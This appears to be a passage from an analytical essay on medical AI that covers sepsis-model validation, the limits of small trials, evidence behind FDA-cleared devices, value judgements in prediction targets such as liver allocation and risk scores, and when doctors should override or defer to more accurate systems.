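Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after the new version of the model went live. The new version ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time and did better than the old one at every site. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients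 or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At the settings that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis.

The new version is harder to interpret than the old one because it combines many decision trees instead of adding up weighted factors. Its improvement gives a defender of London weak evidence that giving up a simple calculation made the system more accurate, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and the hospitals trained the new model on local data. Either change could account for much of the improvement.

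A large hospital group in Massachusetts tested the new version before using it in care, storing its scores without showing them to staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 198,494 visits, the model ranked patients correctly 89% of the time by the consensus definition of sepsis. But in 68% of those visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the model ranked correctly only 75% of the time. A ward doctor who relied on the overall figure would therefore trust the model too much, which is a practical example of the generality problem.

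The silent test is close to what London asks hospitals to do before they adopt a system, but many hospitals have been slow to respond to evidence. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model and 95 were using its replacement. Neither of the 2026 studies examined whether the new version reduces deaths.

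### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰.

If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of a test result this good would be about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but they can't rule out a rate just under that. If hospitals used the system on a million patients, it could make nearly 1,000 serious errors without contradicting the test.

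If testers find no errors in *n* cases, they can rule out error rates above roughly 3/*n*. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 100,000 cases, they would need about 300,000 cases without one. They would also need to recognise every error, which may mean following every patient for years.

The calculation is even less reassuring for small groups. If 30 of the 3,000 test patients have a blood disorder, a perfect record among them is compatible with an error rate of almost 1 in 10 for patients with that disorder. The calculation also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test, so it does not account for distribution shift. The rare but serious errors that Humphreys raised against reliabilism are therefore a practical problem too, because an ordinary trial is too small to find most of them.

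This is an argument for continued monitoring, which can accumulate far more cases than any trial. It is a weaker argument for preferring human judgement, since no doctor has a record of 300,000 error-free cases either. However, people can often notice when a particular case is strange, and a test of average performance does not measure that ability.

### Evidence for devices already on sale

Most medical AI systems have not been tested in a trial like MASAI. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the devices to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health. Only three measured outcomes such as death,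 serious illness or readmission to hospital.

An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It covered the public summaries for 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. Six summaries reported data from a randomised trial, and three reported patient outcomes. Fewer than half gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. By the arithmetic above, a device that made no errors on 300 cases could still have an error rate of 1 in 100.

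This is largely because most devices reach the market through a route in which the company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The earlier product may never have had a clinical trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that trials are expensive, and that the software may be obsolete by the time one ends.

These counts probably make the evidence look somewhat thinner than it is. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that companies may hold unpublished studies. Their search also relied heavily on trials named in the FDA's summaries, so it would tend to miss trials that independent researchers ran after a device was on sale. Some devices do modest jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, and it would be pointless to run a trial that counts deaths for them.

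The other devices may work, but there is usually no public evidence that patients do better when doctors rely on them. Even if the comparison with lithium is sound, it therefore doesn't apply to most AI devices now on sale.

### Language models and open-ended advice

Testing is even harder for general-purpose language models. Researchers can compare a Transpara score with a later diagnosis, but a patient can ask a chatbot anything, and two good answers to the same question may share few sentences. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which experts write a rubric and either people or another language model use it to grade the answers. Evaluators may also break an answer into separate statements and check each against a reference text.

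Rubrics let evaluators compare models, but the scores are hard to translate into risk. An answer that covers nine points out of ten may omit the most important one, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. The results also depend on which questions the evaluators thought to include.

Another difficulty is that a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight physicians with several AI systems on 150 invented primary-care cases in Polish. Each general-purpose model, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, went through the cases only once, so the results can show how good its answers were on that run but not how much they would vary. The paper recommends repeated runs and trials in routine care that measure outcomes relevant to patients.

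A model's score alone is also a poor guide to what happens when doctors use it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Physicians with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, while the model alone scored 92%. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites another trial, in which help from GPT-4 reduced the risk of harm in physicians' decisions about complex cases. Whether a good model helps may therefore depend a great deal on the task and on how people consult it.

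Newer trials have tested AI with patients. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people in the United States used a Google Health app between November 2025 and May 2026 to prepare for a medical appointment. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two structured assistants or to a chatbot with minimal instructions. The task is well defined, and a randomised comparison can show which kind of assistant prepares patients better. But all three groups used a language model, so the trial cannot show whether patients prepare better with one than without one, and better preparation may not lead to better health.

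The primer notes that health outcomes such as mortality matter more to patients but are harder to attribute to a language model, because many other things affect them. A trial of general advice would need a very large number of people to detect an effect on deaths, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the trial finished.

### Which systems meet London's conditions

London asks that AI systems be used only for validated tasks, tested on varied data, compared with standard care in a prospective trial with clinically important outcomes, and audited after adoption. AI-supported breast screening, as tested in the MASAI trial, comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its developers trained and tested the program on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, the program has a single task, and the trial compared it with the best ordinary practice on an outcome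 that matters to women. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Whether they meet the auditing condition depends on whether they check its performance in use, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has called for continuous monitoring. A clinic with inexperienced radiologists or a different program could not assume it would get the same result.

The retinopathy program meets the first condition and has done well in a prospective trial, but the trial measured detection, not what happened to patients afterwards. The second Epic model has good external validation and, at some hospitals, careful local testing, but no trial has shown that its alerts improve outcomes for patients with sepsis. The original Epic model falls well short.

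Language models that give open-ended advice do not meet even the first condition, however capable they are, because nobody can validate a system for every question a patient might ask. A hospital could meet London's conditions by limiting a model to one job, such as checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and testing it on that job in a trial. Patients and doctors who asked it about anything else would be relying on results from a different task.

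## Accuracy when the target involves a value judgement

Some questions depend partly on what people value, such as who should have received a donated liver, or whether two more weeks of intensive care were worth having. No later finding can show whether a system answered these questions correctly, the way a biopsy can show whether a screening program was right to flag a woman. Anyone who wants to judge a system by its accuracy on them first has to say what a correct answer would be.

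Values can enter through the label developers train a system to predict, the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and the step from a prediction to a decision.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many health systems in the United States use software to choose patients with complex needs for extra care. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that one widely used program gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients who were equally ill. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that the program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a proxy for illness. Costs usually rise with illness, but they also depend on access to care, and Black patients had less access. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.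 They studied one program at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

More accurate predictions would not have solved this problem. Suppose two women have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work for appointments, and hers costs $5,000. A program that predicted both figures to the dollar would still put the first woman ahead of the second for extra help.

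Criminal risk scores have a similar flaw. Courts want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but many crimes leave no record, so the developers of programs such as COMPAS use re-arrest as the label. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, point out that a model can predict re-arrest accurately without predicting reoffending accurately, and that heavier policing of Black people probably biases the label against them. Suppose 20% of the people released in each of two districts reoffend, but police catch half of the reoffenders in one district and a quarter in the other. A model that predicted re-arrest perfectly would rate people from the first district as twice as risky on average, at 10% compared with 5%.

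So far these look like measurement mistakes, like Wu and Zhang's use of conviction records to stand for criminality. But choosing a better label can also require a value judgement. A hospital could give extra care to the patients who are most ill or to those it would help most, and these may be different people. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who will drop out because she is moving to another city. A model could correctly rate her as high risk, but extra tutoring wouldn't help her. The most ill patients may likewise gain less from a programme than moderately ill patients, so an accurate measure of illness doesn't show who should get a place.

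### Missed cases and false alarms

Even if everyone accepts the label, accuracy may favour the wrong system. Suppose two models each screen the same 1,000 patients.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| All errors | 105 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 94.0% |

Model A misses 5 cases and raises 100 false alarms. Model B misses 20 cases and raises 40 false alarms, so it makes fewer errors overall. If a missed case does as much harm as *k* false alarms, the harm from A is 5*k* + 100 and the harm from B is 20*k* + 40, so A is better whenever *k* is more than 4. If a false alarm leads to a blood test and a missed case to an untreated cancer, most people would put *k* far above 4 and choose A, the less accurate model. Ranking the models by accuracy treats the two kinds of error as equally harmful (*k* = 1), which is also a value judgement,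 though few people would defend it here.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a system that outputs well-calibrated probabilities. If a patient's chance of illness is *p*, flagging her has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, and clearing her has an expected harm of *kp*. Flagging does less harm when

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The clinicians who proposed cut-offs from 5% to 40% for more extensive ovarian surgery were therefore disagreeing about *k*. By this formula, choosing a 5% cut-off means judging a missed cancer to be as bad as 19 needlessly extensive operations, while choosing 40% means judging it to be as bad as 1.5. More data on the accuracy of ADNEX, the model they would be using, would not resolve this disagreement.

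Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that it forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

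Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do. This is good advice for AI designers. A program that prints "15%" lets the doctor and patient choose *k*, which is already fixed in one that prints "refer".

But probabilities can depend on value judgements too. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that the consequences of error also matter in earlier choices, such as how researchers classify their evidence. One of her examples was a study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists examined the same liver slides but disagreed about which showed tumours. Similarly, if radiologists label every doubtful scan as cancer to be safe, a system trained on their labels will give higher probabilities of cancer than one trained on the labels of less cautious colleagues. Using biopsy results as labels largely avoids this problem,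 but many conditions have no equivalent test.

Developers may also have to choose which people will bear the errors. As Wang and colleagues explain, if an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a calibrated score can't give both groups the same rate of false alarms. The invented figures below show why for a program that flags people as likely to be arrested again.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
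|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Re-arrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not re-arrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share flagged among those not re-arrested | 40% | 10% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the program catches 60% of re-arrests in each. But someone in the first group who would not have been re-arrested is four times as likely to be flagged as a similar person in the second. The developers could equalise these rates by using a different threshold for each group, but a flag would then mean something different in each. Someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and overall accuracy doesn't help with that decision.

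### Livers for younger and older patients

The UK's system for allocating livers shows that a seemingly technical choice of target can matter a great deal. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the aim as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. For each liver, a patient's Transplant Benefit Score is the estimated time they would live with it minus the estimated time they would live without a transplant. The hospital treating the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

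Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score counts only the first five years of survival, apparently because the developers lacked data on longer survival. A transplant that would give someone 40 more years therefore gets little more credit than one that would give six.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response by seven patient organisations, cites a study in which Attia and colleagues modelled the score for patients assessed in Edinburgh. The figures are medians, so the rows do not subtract exactly.

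| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The younger and older patients were equally ill by the usual measures, but the older patients scored almost twice as high. Because predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed, the score mostly ranked patients by how soon they would die without one. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60. A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

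The score also had a plainly factual fault. It predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise similar patients without it, and in its first three years the scheme rarely gave them livers. The developers revised the score in 2022 to correct this. They could correct part of the age problem in the same way, since longer follow-up would bring the score closer to measuring the years of life the scheme is supposed to maximise.

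But people also disagree about whether the scheme should maximise years of life. The patient organisations want it to count quality of life, and quote patients who could not work for years or could barely sleep because of constant itching. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist, told the Financial Times that patients find the bias especially unfair because younger people are more often born with liver disease or develop it as children. Narayanan and colleagues add that weighting years by their quality tends to lower the priority of disabled people. Even the scheme's two official aims can conflict, because the patient who would gain the most years may not be the one closest to death.

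Defenders credit the score with reducing deaths on the waiting list, but the results in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* are more mixed. Depending on the year, between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. A clearer fall in deaths would strongly support the score, but it would not answer the objection of a young patient who had spent years too ill to work.

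In 2025 a draft review of the scheme recommended basing priority on need, with measures of quality of life, and letting patients appeal. *NLOS*, a statement by PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, welcomed these proposals. It also accepted that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose. A score based on need would measure something different from one based on benefit, so testing could not show that either was a more accurate way to allocate livers.

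### Predicting that treatment is futile

Doctors call a treatment futile when they think it is unlikely to work or not worth pursuing. In intensive care, stopping such treatment usually means the patient dies. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could help with these decisions by predicting survival more accurately, but that it can't determine how small a chance is too small. Any cut-off, such as 1% or 0.1%, is arbitrary, and a patient may reasonably want a treatment that will probably fail if the alternative is certain death. People may also agree on the chance of success and still disagree about whether to operate, for example when surgeons could clear a blocked bowel in a patient who is permanently unconscious.

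Futility predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a system rates 100 patients as hopeless, doctors withdraw treatment and all 100 die. The system's record for these patients is perfect, even if ten of them would have survived with treatment. If developers retrain it on those deaths, it may give similar patients an even higher probability of death. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data on patients doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would help, but doctors will treat fewer such patients as they come to trust the system more.

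Prince and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and their discussion of patients' wishes shows why. When a patient can't communicate, relatives misjudge what she would want in a third to a half of cases. A proposed program trained on the patient's own words and records might do better. There is often a fact about what the patient would want, although about 30% of patients change their minds about end-of-life care over time. But patients may prefer that their relatives decide, even if they know that relatives make more mistakes. A hospital that respects this preference would have to rely on the relatives, even if the program were more accurate.

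### Rankings that assume what a patient wants

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a similar concern about IBM's Watson for Oncology. A program that ranks cancer treatments has to rank them by some goal, such as living as long as possible, and a patient may have a different one. Suppose one drug gives an expected 30 months of life with severe side effects, and another gives 24 months with hardly any. A ranking by survival puts the first drug on top. But if a patient values a month with the side effects at only 70% of a month without them, the first drug is worth 21 good months to her and the second is worth 24. The program could predict every outcome correctly and still recommend the wrong drug for her.

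McDougall warned that fixed and hidden values in such programs could return medicine to a time when doctors decided what was best for patients. She asked for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals. Jonathan Birch and colleagues extended the point to diagnosis in 2022, arguing that a threshold built into a system ignores differences in how patients feel about false alarms and missed cases. One woman may accept several needless biopsies to avoid missing a cancer, while another may dread the procedure and prefer to wait. They have different values of *k*, and clinicians should find out what those are.

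### Decisions based only on predictions

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly that we should presume predictive optimization systems to be illegitimate until developers can justify them. They use the term for systems that learn to predict something about a person's future, where an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. They studied eight such systems, in areas including bail, hiring, lending and child protection.

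Besides criticising poor labels, Wang and colleagues object that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. If a court sets higher bail because someone seems likely to reoffend, the higher bail may make reoffending more likely. Relying on predictions can also narrow the choices that officials consider, since a forecast of crime is easier to act on by locking people up than by rehabilitating them. Many social outcomes are also hard to predict, and Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

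A more accurate rule can be worse in other ways. In an imaginary example, the state of West Dakota replaces its minimum driving age with a model that estimates each applicant's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so poorer teenagers have more trouble getting a licence. Families also can't plan, because they no longer know years in advance when a child will be able to drive, as they did under the less accurate age limit.

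The argument is most convincing for decisions such as bail, where the predictions are weak and a person may lose her liberty because of them. It is less convincing for much of medicine. Mirai meets the definition, but the hospital can easily justify using it to offer some women a faster reading. The same four researchers accept in their essay on livers that health is more predictable than crime, and that a health service needs some principled way to choose between patients. Avoiding machine learning would not avoid the problem, since the simpler formula that the UK used before 2018 also involved a choice about what to count.

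### Settling the values first

Someone who puts accuracy first can accept most of these points and reply that people should settle the values before anyone builds a system. A public body could decide which outcome matters, how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, and which groups need protection. Developers would write these decisions into the label and the threshold, where everyone could read them. Accuracy would then be well defined, and testers could measure it without taking a moral position.

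This has considerable merit. Narayanan and colleagues, despite their criticisms, note that individual physicians used to make transplant decisions with little formal reasoning, and that precise rules are open to debate. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose questions that developers and institutions can use to examine whether a predictive task is legitimate. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. Asking it might have prevented the use of cost as a label.

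The reply works best when people agree on the goal and can measure it. A programme of extra care for people with complex needs is meant to help those who are ill, whatever their past medical bills, and Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version whose predictions were fairer and more accurate. The reply can also work when patients have different goals, if each can follow her own. An AI system could report the expected survival and side effects of each cancer drug and let the patient choose, and its accuracy would again be a matter of fact. Patients waiting for livers can't each follow their own goals in this way, because giving one priority makes another wait.

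When people disagree about the target, a public decision can give it authority without making it correct. If a health service adopts five-year survival as its target, researchers can test how well a score predicts it. Accurate predictions don't give patients who think the service should count quality of life a reason to change their minds, though those patients may have reason to respect a fair process. Prince and colleagues suggest surveying local people about when treatment is futile. The results could help a hospital see where people agree, but a patient who wants a treatment that most of her neighbours would refuse has not made a factual error.

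A fair process is also hard to run. Narayanan and colleagues describe how public participation in designing an American kidney-matching algorithm uncovered flaws the developers had missed, but the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use. Publishing a value judgement is of limited use if nobody can get it changed. The British patient group objected to the five-year limit through official channels, without success.

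Finally, the reply assumes somebody chose a target. Wang and colleagues contrast predicting outcomes with imitating past decisions. A college would be doing the second if it trained a model on its admissions officers' choices. The model would learn the officers' trade-offs, including any they had never stated. A language model that recommends treatments has learned in a similar way, from text people wrote and from training on which answers to prefer. A hospital can't publish the rate at which such a model trades months of life against side effects, because nobody set that rate.

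### What an explanation would add

Explaining single outputs does little to expose a bad label. A doctor might learn from an explanation of a cost-based risk score that a patient scored low because she had rarely been to hospital, which sounds like good news. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with actual health across many patients. Narayanan and colleagues complain that public descriptions of the liver score list its inputs prominently, although the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness.

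The liver score shows that being able to read a model may not be enough to spot a problem in it. The score uses interpretable regression models, but separate ones for patients with and without cancer. Its strange treatment of cancer was therefore not obvious from the weights, and detecting it required running the score on a simulated population of patients.

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver, did benefit from information about her own score. She learned of the algorithm by accident, and when she asked the National Health Service about it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a web app, built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, that calculates the score, and used it to discover how the scheme treats younger patients. This gave her a strong objection to the policy, but it did not show that the scheme had misapplied its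 own rules in her case, and there was no appeals process she could have used.

In disputes about futility, families often want to know what kind of reason the doctors have. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when their main reason is that it costs too much. An honest doctor could tell the family this, but a list of the factors behind a survival estimate would not reveal it. Prince and colleagues also think a more accurate prediction may be worth using even if nobody can explain it. That seems right for the survival estimate but not for the decision to stop treatment.

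When an AI ranks cancer drugs for a patient, she would learn most from being told the goal of the ranking. If her doctor says "This drug comes first because it offers the longest expected survival", she knows what to question. The doctor can say this even about an opaque system, as long as its developers gave it that goal. If the system learned by imitating doctors, or is a language model, there may be no such goal. Opacity then does more harm, because it hides a value judgement that nobody has examined. Even without seeing inside the system, researchers could estimate how it tends to weigh side effects against survival by describing the same patient many times and making the side effects worse until the recommendation changed. The doctor would still have to ask the patient how she weighs them.

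## Professionals who follow or override a more accurate system

Often the patient's goals are clear and the remaining question is factual, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. On such questions, a system may be right more often than the doctor who has the final say. She adds nothing to its accuracy if she always follows it, but she will usually be wrong when she overrides it.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

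Suppose a system and a doctor separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The system gets 80 wrong and the doctor gets 150 wrong, including 30 that both get wrong.

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 800 | 120 | 920 |
| System wrong | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the system disagree whenever exactly one is wrong, which happens in 170 cases. The doctor is right in 50 of these, or 29%. Always following the system would expose patients to 80 errors, compared with 150 if she always kept her own answer.

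She could also override the system only in some disputes. If she is right in *r* of these and wrong in *w*, the number of errors is

80 − *r* + *w*.

Overriding therefore helps only if she can identify cases in which she is more likely to be right than wrong. If she could do this perfectly, only the 30 shared errors would remain.

Her confidence may not be a good enough guide. Suppose she feels certain in 30 of the 50 disputes in which she is right, and in 40 of the 120 in which she is wrong. Certainty is then evidence that she is right, because it is 1.8 times as common when she is right as when she is wrong. But overriding the system whenever she feels certain would produce 90 errors, 10 more than never overriding it. Because she is wrong in 120 disputes and right in only 50, a sign has to be more than 2.4 times as common when she is right as when she is wrong before it justifies an override.

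The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose the system clears a scan but the doctor suspects cancer, and she is right in 29% of such disputes. She should order a biopsy if missing a cancer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless biopsy, even though she is probably wrong. Dismissing the system's flag when she sees nothing suspicious is much harder to justify. If the system is right in 71% of those disputes, she should dismiss a flag only if a needless biopsy does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a missed cancer.

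### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs the evidence in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines it. He reviewed about 20 studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professionals. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Professionals were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

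Meehl also described when a professional should ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. It contains no term for broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data, but anyone can see that a broken leg will probably keep him at home.

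Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumbered the good ones. Extra information doesn't necessarily help. In Grove's analysis, clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included interviews with patients.

A doctor can recognise a real exception without an explanation of the system's output, as long as she knows what data the system receives. If she can feel a lump in a patient's breast, and a program that reads only mammograms clears the patient, she has a fact that the program lacked. She should investigate the lump however good the program's record is.

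This is harder with a system that reads a patient's whole record. The doctor may see that the record mentions a rare blood disorder but not know whether the system took it into account. She could delete the disorder from the record and run the system again. If the output does not change, the system probably gave the disorder no weight, though she would still need medical knowledge to decide whether it should have. Test results for patients with the same disorder would also help. If the system was right about only 60% of these patients and doctors about 85%, she would have a good reason to prefer her own judgement, even without knowing why the system does badly.

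### How well people and AI perform together

Experiments suggest that people often fail to pick the right cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all on generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in performance in standard deviations.

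| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The second figure for 2026 is less certain than the first because only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work by hand. Still, the two analyses show the same pattern across almost entirely different experiments.

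The 2024 averages combine two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
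| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But part of the difference may arise because someone who is more accurate than the AI will be right in most disagreements if she keeps her own answer, whereas someone who is less accurate has to identify the exceptions where the AI is wrong.

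The results may be too pessimistic about doctors, because a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and order another test, while a participant judging a hotel review has little besides the review. But access to the patient doesn't guarantee a good override, as the studies of interviews showed. Sánchez also reports experiments in which wrong AI suggestions made people reading mammograms much less accurate, and in which doctors trained to understand AI still followed its bad advice.

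Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its output, made no significant difference to performance in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, AI improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have been the cause.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person review every output. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. The MASAI breast-screening trial did something similar by using the program's score to decide which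 mammograms needed a second radiologist. This saved time without anyone having to settle a dispute with the program.

### Losing the ability to disagree

A doctor can catch a system's errors only if she remains good at the task herself, and relying on the system may gradually make her worse. The best-known evidence of this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

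In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 Polish endoscopists who had become used to such software. Before their clinics introduced it, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without the software, they found them in 22.4%. If the whole drop came from lost skill, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed an adenoma they would once have found. But the study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing.

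A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
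|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while they had it. Their figure afterwards was still higher than at the start, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients and other factors. Neither group became measurably worse. However, the experienced group's results are also compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, where a loss of skill might show first.

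Learning with the software might help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who started with the software performed better in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six endoscopists. These studies show that skill loss is possible but not inevitable, and nobody yet knows how common it is.

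If it does happen, it makes the dilemma worse. Suppose that after years of following the system, the doctor in the first example errs in 200 cases instead of 150, and shares 50 of those errors with the system instead of 30. She would now be right in only 30 of 180 disputes, or 17%. She would have an even stronger reason to follow the system, but could catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Deferring or asking a colleague

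Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in 2021 that once AI systems are more accurate and reliable than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to align their verdicts with the systems'. They also think that following opaque systems conflicts with involving patients in decisions about their care.

The case for deferring to the system is strong when the doctor has no information that it lacks. Overrides then harm patients more than they help, on average, and a doctor's wish to use her own judgement doesn't justify that. But doctors can't have a duty to follow the system in every case, because its past record doesn't cover cases such as a woman with a lump that the program could not detect.

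Even if a doctor's judgement is not good enough to overrule the system in a particular case, she can help to monitor it by recording her own answer before she defers. Suppose a new scanner raises the system's errors from 80 to 200 in every 1,000 cases, and the doctor also gets 50 of those 200 cases wrong. If she merely approves the system's outputs, nobody may notice. If she has been recording her own answers, her disagreements with the system will rise from 170 to 250 in every 1,000 cases, which should prompt the hospital to investigate.

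In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a middle course that they call the rule of disagreement. The doctor goes ahead if the AI's second opinion matches her diagnosis and asks another doctor if it doesn't. This reserves the colleague's time for the cases where it is most useful. In the first example, the doctor and the system are both wrong in about 4% of the cases on which they agree, while the system is wrong in 29% of those on which they disagree.

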